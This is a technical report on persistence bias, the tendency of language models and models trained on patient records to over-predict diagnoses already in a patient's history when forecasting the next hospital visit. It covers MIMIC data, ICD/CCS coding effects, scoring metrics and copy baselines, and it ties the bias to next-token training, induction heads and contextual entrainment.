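# Persistence bias in clinical prediction: why language models repeat diagnoses already in a patient's record

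## Patient records, diagnosis prediction and what persistence bias means

Persistence bias is a model's tendency to predict a patient's past diagnoses more often than they recur, and so to miss diagnoses new to that patient. Researchers have described it mainly in large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. They give the model a patient's hospital history as text and ask what doctors will diagnose at the next visit, and the model's predictions favour conditions already in the history.

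Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EviCare*, illustrate this with a patient whose earlier visits included a coagulation or haemorrhagic disorder, that is, a problem with blood clotting or bleeding. The model predicted the same disorder for the next visit, on no better ground than its presence in the record. Such disorders are usually acute, Zhang and colleagues point out: they come on, doctors treat them, and they pass. (The paper shortens the name to "CHD", an abbreviation that also stands for coronary heart disease and for congenital heart disease.)

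The word "usually" is needed because the label covers many different conditions. AHCPR's *Clinical Classifications for Health Policy Research, Version 2*, an early edition of the US government list that defines the category, includes both haemophilia and low platelet counts in it. Haemophilia is inherited and lifelong, so the same prediction would be correct for a patient who has it. Whether a repeated prediction is a mistake therefore depends on the illness and on how the record labels it.

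### What the record contains

A longitudinal health record follows one person through many visits. Each visit has a date and entries for diagnoses, procedures, medicines and laboratory results. *ReLMem* (2026), a paper on compressing long histories for language models, includes a patient whose 15 visits come to 39,360 tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes. The paper prints the diagnoses for visits 1, 10, 14 and 15. Diabetes and chronic kidney disease appear at all four, a heart attack only at visit 10, and acute bronchitis only at visit 15. Even a permanent illness can be missing from the entries for one visit and reappear later, as with this patient's hypertensive chronic kidney disease, which appears at visits 1, 14 and 15 but not at visit 10.

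Hospitals record diagnoses as codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD). The current American version has more than 70,000 codes, too many for most prediction studies, so researchers usually group them with the Clinical Classifications Software (CCS), a free tool from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ). According to AHRQ's *Clinical Classifications Software (CCS) for ICD-9-CM*, the original tool groups over 14,000 diagnosis codes from the ninth revision into a much smaller set of categories. AHRQ's *Clinical Classifications Software Refined (CCSR) for ICD-10-CM Diagnoses* describes its successor for the tenth revision, which has over 530 categories and lets one code belong to several.

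The grouping affects what counts as new. CCS puts diabetes without complications in one category and diabetes with complications in another, so a patient whose long-standing diabetes starts to damage the kidneys can get a "new" diagnosis for the same disease. Most pneumonias share a single category, so a second pneumonia five years after the first, from a different germ, looks like a repeat of the old diagnosis.

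AHRQ also sorts codes by whether the condition is chronic. Its older definition, in the *Central Distributor SID* documentation, counts a condition as chronic if it lasts at least 12 months and either limits a person's independence and social life or requires continuing treatment. The current version, *Chronic Condition Indicator Refined (CCIR) for ICD-10-CM*, lists diabetes, high blood pressure and most mental health conditions as chronic, and influenza, bacterial infections and pregnancy as not chronic. AHRQ makes no determination for some codes, such as those that record the external cause of an illness or injury.

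Predictions that repeat an earlier diagnosis are often right because many conditions are chronic. Gao, Rajamohan and colleagues (2026) observe in *Scaling Recurrence-aware Foundation Models for Clinical Records via Next-Visit Prediction* that once a diagnosis such as hypertension enters a record, it tends to reappear at nearly every later visit. Acute conditions can also recur, but a first heart attack does not make a second one likely at the next visit.

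### The MIMIC datasets

Much of the research on next-visit diagnosis uses two collections of records from one hospital, the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The older one, *MIMIC-III Clinical Database* (Johnson, Pollard and Mark, 2016), covers more than forty thousand people who stayed in the hospital's critical care units between 2001 and 2012. The newer one, *MIMIC-IV* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024), also includes emergency department patients and runs from 2008 to 2022. It covers 364,627 people, of whom 223,452 were admitted to the hospital at least once, for a total of 546,028 admissions. To protect privacy, the curators moved each patient's dates into the future by a random amount, the same for all of that patient's visits, so the order of the visits and the gaps between them stay the same.

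The diagnoses in MIMIC are billing codes. According to MIMIC's *diagnoses_icd* page, trained coders assign them from the signed clinical notes when the patient leaves hospital. A model that predicts the next visit's diagnoses is therefore predicting what the hospital will bill for, which is close but not identical to what the patient will have. The data also come from a single institution in Boston, so asthma that another clinic diagnosed ten years ago counts as new if the Boston hospital first codes it this year. Because the two collections overlap in time as well as place, a finding that holds in both has less support than one that holds in two separate hospitals.

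Prediction studies use only some of these records, because a patient with a single visit has no next visit to predict. Zhang and colleagues kept 5,449 patients from MIMIC-III and 79,393 from MIMIC-IV. These patients all came back to hospital and are likely to be sicker than those who did not.

| | MIMIC-III | MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 5,449 | 79,393 |
| Average visits per patient | 2.60 | 4.15 |
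| Average diagnosis categories per visit | 12.08 | 11.30 |
| Of these, new to the patient | 6.15 | 4.82 |
| Distinct categories in the dataset | 285 | 842 |

In Zhang and colleagues' figures, about half the diagnoses at a visit are new in MIMIC-III and somewhat fewer in MIMIC-IV. If the averages include first visits, where every diagnosis is new by definition, the share at later visits is much lower, around a fifth to a quarter. MIMIC-IV has 842 categories, more than either AHRQ scheme alone, presumably because the hospital changed from ICD-9 to ICD-10 during the period and each coding system maps to its own set of categories. Where those sets name a disease differently, an old illness could look new after the change.

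### The prediction task

Next-visit prediction means predicting the set of diagnoses at a patient's next visit from all the earlier visits. C₁ is the set of diagnosis categories at the first visit, C₂ is the set at the second, and so on up to Cₜ, the most recent. The patient's history H contains every category in these sets, and the model has to predict Cₜ₊₁, the set at the next visit. A diagnosis in Cₜ₊₁ is repeated if it is also in H and novel if it is not. Visit t+1 is a novel diagnosis's first onset in the record. Zhang and colleagues score models once on all of Cₜ₊₁ and once on only the novel diagnoses.

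Researchers predict a whole visit at a time partly because some datasets do not show the order of diagnoses within a visit. In *CPLLM*, Ben Shoham and Rappoport (2023) wanted to predict each patient's next single diagnosis, and could do so in an intensive care database that records a time for every diagnosis. MIMIC-IV has only admission and discharge times, so there they made predictions about the next admission instead.

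### How the models differ

A language model learns by predicting the next token. During training, it receives the start of a passage and assigns a probability to every token that could follow. After "the patient has type 2", a well-trained model gives "diabetes" a high probability. Training software calculates a penalty of −log p for each prediction, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is near zero when p is close to 1 and large when p is small. The software then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make that token more probable. Developers repeat this over an enormous quantity of text. To produce an answer, the trained model picks a token, adds it to the text, and predicts the next one.

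A prompted language model receives a patient's record as text, along with a question, without having been trained on the prediction task. Zhang and colleagues tested two, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, in versions with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Both are small open models, much weaker than the leading commercial systems of 2026, and the coagulation example comes from this class of model. Such a model may have learned a good deal of medicine from its training text, but it has had no direct practice at estimating how often a given illness returns at a patient's next visit.

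Record-trained models get that practice because their developers train them on the coded histories of many patients, with the later visits as the right answers. Gao and colleagues trained RAVEN on records from NYU Langone Health in New York, which had data on about 1.29 million patients from 2013 to 2023. RAVEN scores all possible events at the next visit in one step. For comparison, they prompted MedGemma-27B, a medical language model, with patient histories written out as text. The two kinds of model usually differ in their output too. *Coverage-Aware Reasoning with Medical Tokens for Diagnosis Prediction* (2026) says the usual record-trained model scores a fixed list of diagnoses, whereas a language model composes its answer token by token and can explain it in words.

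Some of the record-trained models that Gao and colleagues used for comparison also learn by predicting the next token, with medical codes in place of words, so next-token training does not distinguish them from language models. Some models also fall between the two types. Ben Shoham and Rappoport took existing language models, including Llama 2, and trained them further on patient histories to give a yes or no for one disease at a time. They left out patients who already had the disease at their first visit and cut off each remaining patient's history before the disease appeared. This design prevents a model from scoring by repeating the target disease, but also from showing persistence bias about that disease.

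### Three outcomes in one patient

An invented patient with three admissions shows why repetition alone is not the problem.

| Condition | Admission 1 | Admission 2 | Model's prediction for admission 3 | Admission 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Influenza | yes | no | yes | no |
| Heart failure | no | no | no | yes |

The model was right to repeat the diabetes diagnosis, although this required no medical insight, since a rule that copied the last visit would have done the same. Predicting influenza again after the illness had passed is the kind of error that persistence bias refers to. The model also missed heart failure, which was a novel diagnosis.

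Only the influenza error is strictly over-prediction, and one such error does not establish a bias. Suppose 1,000 patients have influenza somewhere in their records and 30 of them have it again at the next visit. A model that predicts influenza for 30 of the 1,000 has no persistence bias about influenza, even if some of its predictions are for the wrong patients, while a model that predicts it for 400 has a large bias. For diabetes the true figure might be 900, so a model that repeated the diagnosis 900 times would not be over-predicting it.

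The missed heart failure may be related to the influenza error. If the model can name only two conditions, influenza took a place that heart failure could have had. The model may also have missed heart failure because the earlier visits contain no sign of heart trouble, or because it fails to link diabetes with heart disease. Removing influenza from the list would correct that error but would not add heart failure.

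Zhang and colleagues' case study of a real patient from MIMIC-III shows that a model can repeat earlier diagnoses without over-predicting them. The patient's history included heart failure, acute pancreatitis and complications of surgery, and the next visit brought ten diagnosis categories. Qwen3 predicted three of them correctly. Two were repeats, heart failure and surgical complications, and the model's explanations referred to their presence in the history. The third, atherosclerosis outside the heart, was not among the earlier diagnoses that the paper prints. Neither were the model's two wrong predictions, pulmonary heart disease and nonspecific chest pain. Zhang and colleagues attribute the correct predictions mainly to repetition, which is fair. But both repeats were correct and the model did not predict the pancreatic disorder again, so it did not over-predict the past. Its failure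 with this patient was missing anaemia, high blood pressure and coronary disease.

### One name for several descriptions

Researchers have no settled term for this tendency. Zhang and colleagues write that language models "overfit to historically observed diagnoses", and elsewhere that they repeat them. "Overfit" is used loosely here, because it normally describes a model that has fitted its training data too closely, and a prompted model has had no training on the task. Gao and colleagues write of models "echoing prior diagnoses". An earlier paper on the same approach, *Foundation Models for Clinical Records at Health System Scale* (2025), warns of systems that "primarily repeat patient history" and do little to predict new disease. The last two warnings concern models trained on patient records, so the problem is not limited to chatbots.

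From here on, this report uses "persistence bias" for all of these descriptions, but adds a condition that the looser terms omit. To show a bias, a study has to compare how often the model predicts that old diagnoses will return with how often they do. This comparison is needed because a model can be right to repeat many diagnoses if most of its patients have chronic illnesses.

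## How tests separate new diagnoses from repeated ones

Before scoring a model, researchers split the diagnoses at the next visit (Cₜ₊₁) into repeated diagnoses (R), which are already in the patient's history (H), and novel diagnoses (N), which are not.

A novel diagnosis is new to the patient but not necessarily rare. In *Risk Horizons*, Qu and Färber (2026) found that only 2.2% of novel diagnoses in their MIMIC-IV data were absent from every patient's earlier record.

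### Scoring a list of predictions

The model produces a top-k list, L, usually of 5, 10 or 20 diagnoses. Zhang and colleagues score it in two ways. Their visit-level precision@k is the average, over all test visits, of

|L ∩ Cₜ₊₁| / min(k, |Cₜ₊₁|)

The top line is the number of correct predictions. The bottom line is either k or the number of true diagnoses, whichever is smaller. Their code-level accuracy@k adds up all the visits before dividing:

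(sum of |L ∩ Cₜ₊₁| over all visits) / (sum of |Cₜ₊₁| over all visits)

Suppose a model lists ten diagnoses for each of two patients. One patient has 4 diagnoses at the next visit, and the list includes 2 of them. The other has 16, and the list includes 8. Precision@10 is the average of 2/4 and 8/10, or 65%. Accuracy@10 pools the two patients' diagnoses, which gives the second patient more weight, and is 10/20, or 50%. It is lower here because it counts all 16 of the second patient's diagnoses, although a list of ten could include at most 10.

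The names accuracy@k and precision@k are a little misleading. Precision normally means the share of predictions that are correct, and recall means the share of true diagnoses that the model finds. Accuracy@k is a form of recall, and so is this version of precision@k whenever a visit has fewer than k diagnoses to find. A visit usually has fewer than ten novel diagnoses, so a model that finds two out of four scores 50% at k = 10, however implausible its other eight predictions are.

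Qu and Färber use ordinary recall@10, which always divides by the full number of true diagnoses. Five correct predictions for a patient with 16 diagnoses would score 31% on this measure but 50% on Zhang and colleagues' precision@10, so scores from the two papers are not comparable. Qu and Färber also report nDCG@10, which gives more credit for correct diagnoses near the top of the list.

To test only new diagnoses, Zhang and colleagues score predictions against N instead of Cₜ₊₁. In their system, EviCare, a model trained on patient records supplies candidate diagnoses to a language model. The novel task uses a separate prompt that includes only the most recent visit, and its candidate list leaves out every diagnosis the patient has had before. The language model therefore can't repeat an old diagnosis, and its score reflects only how well it ranks new ones.

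Zhang and colleagues write that they tested the two plain language models with the same prompt template, but they don't specify whether those models could include old diagnoses in their answers. If so, old diagnoses may have taken up places in the models' lists, and the comparison with EviCare would be uneven.

### Lists with the same score

In a hypothetical example, a patient's next visit has ten diagnoses, five old (already in the record) and five new. Model A predicts eight old diagnoses, five of them correct, and two new ones, both wrong. Model B predicts five old diagnoses, four of them correct, and five new ones, one of them correct. Both models score 50% overall, with five of ten predictions correct, but only B identifies a new diagnosis.

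A's zero looks like evidence of persistence bias. But the share of new diagnoses that a model finds, its novel recall, doesn't measure over-prediction of old ones. Two more models with the same overall score show this:

| | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old diagnoses listed (correct) | 8 (5) | 5 (4) | 5 (5) | 8 (4) |
| New diagnoses listed (correct) | 2 (0) | 5 (1) | 5 (0) | 2 (1) |
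| Overall score | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Novel recall | 0% | 20% | 0% | 20% |
| Old diagnoses predicted ÷ old diagnoses that recurred | 1.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.6 |

Model C also predicts no new diagnoses correctly. All five it predicts are wrong, but it predicts exactly as many recurrences as occur. Model D over-predicts recurrences as much as Model A does, but still correctly predicts a new diagnosis.

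The last row divides the number of past diagnoses that the model predicts will return by the number that do, |L ∩ H| / |R|. In a real test, both numbers would be totals over many patients. A ratio above 1 means the model predicts too many recurrences. This ratio is an illustration, not an established metric in this field.

The closest published figure is a chart by Zhang and colleagues that divides each model's predictions into old and new diagnoses. Most of the language models' predictions were old diagnoses, but this doesn't show that the models over-predicted them, because the chart doesn't include how many actually recurred.

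Even the ratio can mislead when the list has a fixed length. Suppose a patient has 20 past diagnoses, each with a 40% chance of returning, and there are 400 possible new diagnoses, each with a 1% chance. On average, 8 old diagnoses will return and 4 new ones will appear. A model that assigns these exact probabilities will fill a list of ten with old diagnoses, because each is far more likely than any new one. Zhang and colleagues note that choosing the k most probable diagnoses is best when the list can hold only k. A model with correct probabilities can therefore have a ratio of 10 to 8, or 1.25, and a novel recall of zero.

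For models that give a probability for every diagnosis, adding up the probabilities of the old ones is better. Here that gives 20 × 0.4 = 8, which matches the number that return. Prompted language models often give only a list. The prompt in *ReLMem* asks for all likely diagnoses, with no fixed number. The model therefore does not have to fill ten places, but it could still leave out new diagnoses that are individually unlikely.

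### Copying as a baseline

The copy-last baseline, which Qu and Färber include in their comparisons, predicts that the next visit will have the same diagnoses as the last one (L = Cₜ). Its novel recall is always zero because every diagnosis it predicts is already in the patient's history. Its overall score shows how well repetition alone predicts diagnoses in a particular group of patients. If a language model's overall score is no higher, that score is not evidence that the model can do more than copy.

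Zhang and colleagues compare EviCare with nine other models, but not with a rule that only repeats the diagnoses already in a patient's record. Their results therefore don't show how much of the language models' overall score such a rule would have achieved.

Copy-last misses illnesses that are absent from the last visit's entries and then return, as hypertensive kidney disease did in the *ReLMem* patient described earlier. Copying the whole history would catch every repeated diagnosis but would over-predict heavily in a long record. If 8 of a patient's 30 past diagnoses return, this method would predict 30 repeats, 3.75 times the actual number.

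Visits in Qu and Färber's data have 16.49 diagnoses on average, so a top-ten list copied from a patient's record has to leave some out. Copying the ten diagnoses that appear most often in the record would probably do better than copying ten at random.

### Tests of first onset

Researchers who want to predict one disease can leave out patients who already have it. This is the same idea as scoring only N, applied to a single disease.

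Gao and colleagues drop a case if the patient's input history contains any code for the disease. They also drop it if the disease first appears within a year after the point of prediction. Without this gap, a model could score well by detecting that doctors were already investigating the disease. However, the gap also excludes illnesses that are about to appear, which may be the ones a hospital most wants to know about. Gao and colleagues also tested their model on EHRSHOT, a public set of Stanford patient records. Its tasks cover first diagnoses in the year after a hospital stay. They exclude patients who already have the diagnosis, but they don't include a gap.

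Acute illnesses need different rules because a patient can have the same one several times. *FoMoH* (Pang, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark built on records from Columbia University's medical centre in New York. For chronic conditions such as coeliac disease, lupus and high blood pressure, it excludes patients who already have the disease. For heart attacks, it instead requires 180 days between diagnoses, so that each one counts as a separate event. It accepts only diagnoses from emergency or inpatient visits, and leaves out the code for a past heart attack. A second heart attack is therefore a new event to predict, whereas next-visit scoring would count it as a repeated diagnosis even if it came ten years after the first.

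Pang and colleagues also limit each test to patients at risk. For type 2 diabetes, these include people over 35 who are overweight. This makes the test harder because a model gains less from distinguishing old or ill patients from young, healthy ones.

Most onset tests report AUROC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk score to a random patient who develops the disease than to a random patient who doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5. Many also report AUPRC, which summarises precision across all possible thresholds for raising an alarm. Guessing gives an AUPRC equal to the frequency of the disease, which was about 0.0005 in Gao and colleagues' two-year test for pancreatic cancer (143 positives among 283,814 cases).

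Like Ben Shoham and Rappoport's study, these tests can't detect persistence bias about the disease they cover. The same limit applies to checks of calibration, which compare predicted risks with how often the disease occurs, much as the ratio in the table does. Gao and colleagues checked calibration on their onset cases, so their results don't show whether the model over-predicts old diagnoses.

### The on-time rate

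Another approach keeps all the patients and looks at when the model first predicted the disease. *Foundation Models for Clinical Records at Health System Scale* defines the on-time rate for a disease as

(true positives at or before first onset) / (all true positives)

One evaluation method scores each patient rather than each prediction. A patient is a true positive if they develop the disease and the model predicts it at any point in their record. If the first prediction comes after the diagnosis is in the record, the patient still counts as a true positive but not as on time, because the model may only have been repeating the diagnosis.

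Suppose 100 patients develop dementia after their first visit. A model flags 80 of them, 20 by the time of the first diagnosis and 60 afterwards, so its on-time rate is 20/80, or 25%. A second model flags only 10 patients, all on time, and scores 100%, although it flags half as many patients on time as the first model.

In their Methods section, Gao and colleagues give a formula that avoids this problem by dividing by all patients who developed the disease, excluding those who had it at their first visit. With this formula, the two models score 20% and 10%. But elsewhere in the paper they describe the measure as a share of true positives, as in the 2025 version, so it is unclear whether figures from the two papers are comparable.

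Neither formula counts false alarms, so a model that predicted dementia for every patient at their first visit would score 100% on both. Reports of the on-time rate should therefore include precision, and reports of the 2025 version should also include the share of patients flagged.

### How coding detail changes what counts as new

Full ICD codes divide diseases more finely than CCS categories do, so they make more diagnoses look new. In ICD-10, I50 is the heading for heart failure, I50.22 is chronic systolic heart failure, and I50.23 is the same condition with an acute worsening. If a hospital records I50.22 at one visit and I50.23 at the next, a test that uses full codes counts the second diagnosis as new, while a test that uses only the I50 heading counts it as a repeat.

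Two papers that both use MIMIC-IV report very different shares of novel diagnoses:

| | Zhang and colleagues | Qu and Färber |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 79,393 | 34,775 |
| Average visits per patient | 4.15 | 2.82 |
| What counts as one diagnosis | CCS category | full ICD code |
| Average diagnoses per visit | 11.30 | 16.49 |
| Share that is novel | 43% | 71.8% |

The 43% comes from dividing 4.82 novel categories per visit by 11.30 total categories per visit. If these averages include first visits, which Zhang and colleagues don't specify, the average patient has 4.15 visits × 4.82 = 20.0 novel categories, of which 11.3 come from the first visit. That leaves 8.7 for the other 3.15 visits, or about 2.8 per visit, which is 24% if all visits have a similar number of categories. Qu and Färber's 71.8% covers only next visits, so it may be fairer to compare it with 24% than with 43%.

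Code detail probably explains much of this gap, but the papers differ in other ways that would also raise Qu and Färber's figure. Their patients have fewer visits, so there is less history where an earlier diagnosis could appear. About 37% of their diagnosis codes are ICD-9 and 63% are ICD-10, and they describe no conversion between the two. Every visit in their data has at least one diagnosis, one procedure and one medicine, which suggests that they dropped visits missing any of the three. A diagnosis from a dropped visit would look new the next time it appeared. Neither paper varies these factors one at a time, so their separate effects are unknown.

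Qu and Färber's figures for procedures and medicines fit the idea that finer codes produce more novelty. Their vocabulary has 36,617 entries for procedures, and 86.6% of next-visit procedures are novel. They group medicines by chemical type into 246 entries, and 33.9% of next-visit medicines are novel. This is weak evidence because people take the same medicine for years and seldom have the same operation twice.

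Fine codes can also make a model look more biased than it is. Suppose a patient's ten chronic illnesses all continue, but the hospital codes four of them slightly differently at the next visit. A model that predicts all ten old codes has a ratio of predicted to recorded repeats of 10 to 6, or 1.67. With broader categories the ratio is 10 to 10, and the apparent bias disappears. Broad categories can have the opposite effect, as with the second pneumonia described earlier.

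### Old illnesses that look new

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the onset date in a record is only a proxy for the true one and may come later. Someone can have diabetes for years before a doctor tests for it. A model that predicts the diagnosis from earlier high blood sugar results gets credit for a novel diagnosis, even though the patient already had the disease. Recognising an existing disease may be just as useful to the patient as forecasting a future one, but it is a different ability.

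The choice of codes also changes the onset date. Gao and colleagues' definition of dementia includes prescriptions for dementia drugs such as donepezil, as well as mild cognitive impairment, a milder condition that doesn't always lead to dementia. A patient can therefore meet the definition years before a doctor diagnoses dementia.

Stricter definitions reduce false onsets. For type 2 diabetes, Pang and colleagues require diagnoses on two separate days, or one diagnosis plus either a diabetes drug or two high results on a long-term blood sugar test. Gao and colleagues point out that such rules can be hard to use at another hospital that records drugs and tests differently.

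Changes in coding also make old diagnoses look new. Unspecified congestive heart failure was 428.0 in ICD-9, and the usual ICD-10 code for unspecified heart failure is I50.9. A program that compares the codes directly will count the same heart failure as a new diagnosis when a patient's record switches from ICD-9 to ICD-10.

Pang and colleagues convert the old codes with an official US government mapping. Where an old code has several possible replacements, they choose the most frequent one. If that code is absent from their data, they use a broader one. They drop old codes that the mapping doesn't cover. Each of these steps can leave a patient's history with a different code from the one doctors use later, or with no code at all. Conversion therefore reduces false novelty but doesn't eliminate it. Losses can be large when the coding systems differ more. Gao and colleagues could carry over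 only 29% of diagnosis events when they translated the Stanford records into their own model's codes.

A short history has a similar effect. Suppose a hospital records a lifelong illness at 70% of a patient's visits, at random. If the patient has only one earlier visit, that visit's record has a 30% chance of omitting the illness, so the illness will look new in 30% of the next visits that record it. With two earlier visits the figure is 9%, and with three it is under 3%. But a hospital that omits an illness once may well omit it again, so a few more visits may help less than this calculation suggests.

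Researchers can require a longer history before they count a diagnosis as new, but they lose data. Pang and colleagues generally require at least two years of records before the point of prediction, and three for schizophrenia. Qu and Färber found that requiring at least four visits per patient instead of two would cut their prediction cases from 63,168 to 27,452, and they kept the minimum at two.

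The history used for scoring may also be longer than the history the model receives. To save space, Qu and Färber give their language models only the most recent visit. If a diagnosis from three visits ago returns at the next visit, the model has no earlier entry to copy and has to infer the illness from other information. Ranking that diagnosis highly still counts as repetition.

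## Theory: why training on the next token could favour repetition

Zhang and colleagues attribute the repetition of old diagnoses to the next-token prediction objective used to train language models, which they say "favors contextually familiar outputs". They support this only by citing OpenAI's 2019 paper on GPT-2, an early general-purpose language model.

Zhang and colleagues did not run an experiment to isolate the training objective as the cause of repetition. That would take two models with the same size, data and input, one trained to predict the next token and the other trained in some other way. They compare language models with record-trained models, which differ in objective, training data, input format and form of answer. The objective may be the cause, but any of the other differences could have produced the same results.

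### What the training loss rewards

The cross-entropy loss is the average, over a text of T tokens, of the −log p penalty described earlier:

Loss = −(1/T) × Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the token at position t, and the vertical bar means "given the tokens before it".

Suppose that a certain kind of passage ends with the word "influenza" a fraction r of the time, and that the model gives this ending a probability p. Its average penalty is

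L(p) = −r log p − (1 − r) log(1 − p)

The slope of this curve is −r/p + (1 − r)/(1 − p), which is zero only when p = r. The curve rises on both sides of that point, so the average loss is lowest when the model predicts the true probability. If influenza recurs in 3% of patients, a model that predicts 3% has an average loss of 0.13 (using natural logarithms), compared with 0.52 for a model that predicts 40% and 0.21 for one that predicts 0.1%.

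The same holds for any number of possible tokens. If q is the true distribution, the average loss is

−Σ q log p = −Σ q log q + Σ q log(q/p)

The first term on the right does not depend on the model. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when p equals q everywhere and positive otherwise. The objective alone therefore favours predicting repeated diagnoses at the rate they occur, and a model that over-predicts them has a higher loss.

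This argument describes a model at the minimum of its loss, which real models, with finite size and data, do not reach. The "true" probabilities are also only those of the training text. A model trained on web pages learns which words tend to follow others there, and this may be a poor guide to what a Boston hospital will code at a patient's next admission. The argument also does not cover the further training that developers use to make chatbots follow instructions, which often has other objectives.

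### How training could still produce a bias

Gao and colleagues describe one way that training on patient records could favour repetition. Most events in a record are repeats, so they account for much of the training signal, and a model can lower its loss by repeating a chronic condition at every visit after it first appears. The problem can also arise without next-token training. Gao and colleagues' own model, RAVEN, predicts a whole visit at once, and they had to reduce the weight of repeated events during training to counter it.

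Suppose 80 of every 100 diagnoses in the training data are repeats. Reducing the loss on each repeat by 0.1 lowers the total loss per 100 diagnoses by 8, while the same improvement on each new diagnosis lowers it by only 2. A small model, or one trained on little data, will therefore probably learn to predict repeats first.

But a model that is good at predicting repeats should have learned how often each illness returns. The imbalance in the loss therefore explains missed new diagnoses better than it explains over-predicted old ones. To over-predict old diagnoses, the model would also have to fail to distinguish between illnesses. In the earlier example, influenza returned in 30 of 1,000 patients and diabetes in 900 of 1,000. A model that has learned only that past diagnoses tend to return might give every one of these patients a probability of 46.5%. It would then predict 465 cases of influenza,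 which is far too many, and 465 of diabetes, which is far too few. This model has a persistence bias for influenza and the opposite bias for diabetes, but a test that pooled the two would find no bias, because the predicted total of 930 is correct.

Prompted language models learn mainly from ordinary text, which is also repetitive. An article that mentions a person or a drug once will usually do so again. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) measures this repetition in two ways. "Frequency" is how often a word that has already appeared comes up again, and "reliability" is how often it is then followed by the same word as before. In the paper's worked example, a word pair could repeat at four points and does so at two, so reliability is one half. If word pairs repeat more reliably in general text than diagnoses do in patients, a model that carried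 this pattern over to medical records would predict too many recurrences. This is a plausible cause of persistence bias, but it remains a conjecture.

### Circuits that copy from the prompt

Researchers have found parts of language models that do this kind of copying. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which contain many attention heads. These are small components that move information from earlier tokens to the current one. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studied induction heads, which continue repeated patterns. If token B followed token A earlier in the text and A appears again, an induction head makes B more probable.

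*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of language models, describes how two kinds of head do this together in a small model with two layers. A head in the first layer adds information about the previous token to each token. When A appears for the second time, an induction head in the second layer finds B, the token that followed the first A, and copies it. If a patient's record listed "diabetes, hypertension" at one visit, the model would be more likely to write "hypertension" after writing "diabetes" in its answer. The mechanism is more complex in larger models.

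Copying is also useful. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that Olsson and colleagues found that removing induction heads eliminated most of a model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt. A model without these heads might repeat fewer old diagnoses, but it would probably also make less use of the patient's history.

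The order of a list may affect how strongly these heads respond. *France or Spain or Germany or France* (2026) examined induction heads in Llama-2-7B, using sentences that name the same item twice in a list of alternatives. The heads were most active when a phrase had the same wording in consecutive sentences. A hospital record that lists diagnoses in a similar order at every visit could therefore encourage more copying than one in which the order varies, although the study did not use medical records.

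*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) provides the most direct test of whether the training loss creates these heads. Its training method, HAPAX, leaves out the loss on tokens that a model could predict by induction, which removes the direct reward for copying. In ordinary training, induction heads emerge abruptly early on. With HAPAX this jump did not occur, and the heads were weaker but did not disappear. The paper suggests that information about the previous token has other uses, such as joining word fragments into words, and that later heads can then exploit it. It also reports traces of the pattern in an untrained model with random weights. The loss on repeated text therefore strengthens copying, which gives Zhang and colleagues' claim some support, but it is not the whole cause. Strong copying heads also do not by themselves make a model predict recurrences too often.

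Induction also needs a cue, because A has to appear again before the head copies B. In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found a broader effect that needs no cue, which they call contextual entrainment. They put a short text before a factual question and measured how the model's probabilities changed. Words in the added text became more likely as answers even when they were irrelevant. For example, putting the single word "Promotion" before a question about the colour of mangoes made "Promotion" a more probable answer. The added words typically started with probabilities between 0.00001 and 0.001, and these could rise 10 to 100 times. Even a 100-fold rise from 0.001 gives a probability of only 10%, so a random word would seldom become the model's answer.

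Niu and colleagues found the effect in all five models they tested, including Llama-3.1-8B, the size and version of Llama that Zhang and colleagues used. In *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026), Liu and Chu then found it for whole sentences in 26 models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. In one test they put a true but unhelpful statement, such as "Paris is part of France", before a question about which country Tokyo is in. Accuracy fell from 79.4% to 44.7% for the base Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 79.2% to 73.0% for the version trained to follow instructions, which is the better guide to how a chatbot would behave.

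Liu and Chu also switched off the 2% to 4% of attention heads most consistently involved, and the average increase in a repeated sentence's log-probability per token fell from 2.02 to 1.11. Switching off the same number of random heads made almost no difference. This is good evidence that specific heads cause much of the effect. Repeating the experiment with patient records could show whether the model then predicts fewer old diagnoses.

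Larger models resist some kinds of copying better. In the Qwen3 family, Liu and Chu's measure fell from 3.91 in a model with 0.6 billion parameters to 3.35 in one with 32 billion, which is a modest decline. Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *Better and Worse with Scale*, found that the trend depends on what the prompt contains. They compared models with 111 million to 13 billion parameters and measured the increase in a word's logit, its score before the model converts scores into probabilities:

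| Text before the question | Increase in the smallest model | Increase in the largest model |
|---|---|---|
| A false answer to the question | 9.69 | 2.30 |
| A true statement on a related subject | 7.06 | 3.90 |
| A random word | 0.82 | 1.97 |

A past diagnosis most closely resembles the related statement, so these figures suggest that its influence should weaken as models grow. However, the result is weak evidence about the leading commercial systems, because the models tested are old and even the largest is small by 2026 standards.

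A more basic difficulty in applying these experiments to diagnosis is that a past diagnosis, unlike a random word in the prompt, should affect the answer. If 10% of all patients have diabetes at their next visit, and 90% of those with diabetes in their record do, a good model will raise its probability from 10% to 90% when the record contains the diagnosis. Entrainment causes persistence bias only if it pushes the probability above the actual recurrence rate. The random-word results make this plausible because they show that some of the increase is unrelated to meaning, but they do not establish how large that share is for a diagnosis or whether other parts of the model offset it.

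### How repetitive medical records are

Wornow, Bedi and colleagues (2024), in *Context Clues*, measured repetition in the records of half a million patients from one academic medical centre. They counted n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive items (events in a record, or words in a text), and defined the repetition rate as

RRₙ = (number of distinct n-grams that occur more than once) / (number of distinct n-grams)

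For example, a record might list diabetes, hypertension, influenza, diabetes and hypertension, in that order. Two of its three distinct diagnoses occur more than once, so RR₁ is 67%. Only one of its three distinct pairs of neighbouring diagnoses, "diabetes, hypertension", occurs more than once, so RR₂ is 33%.

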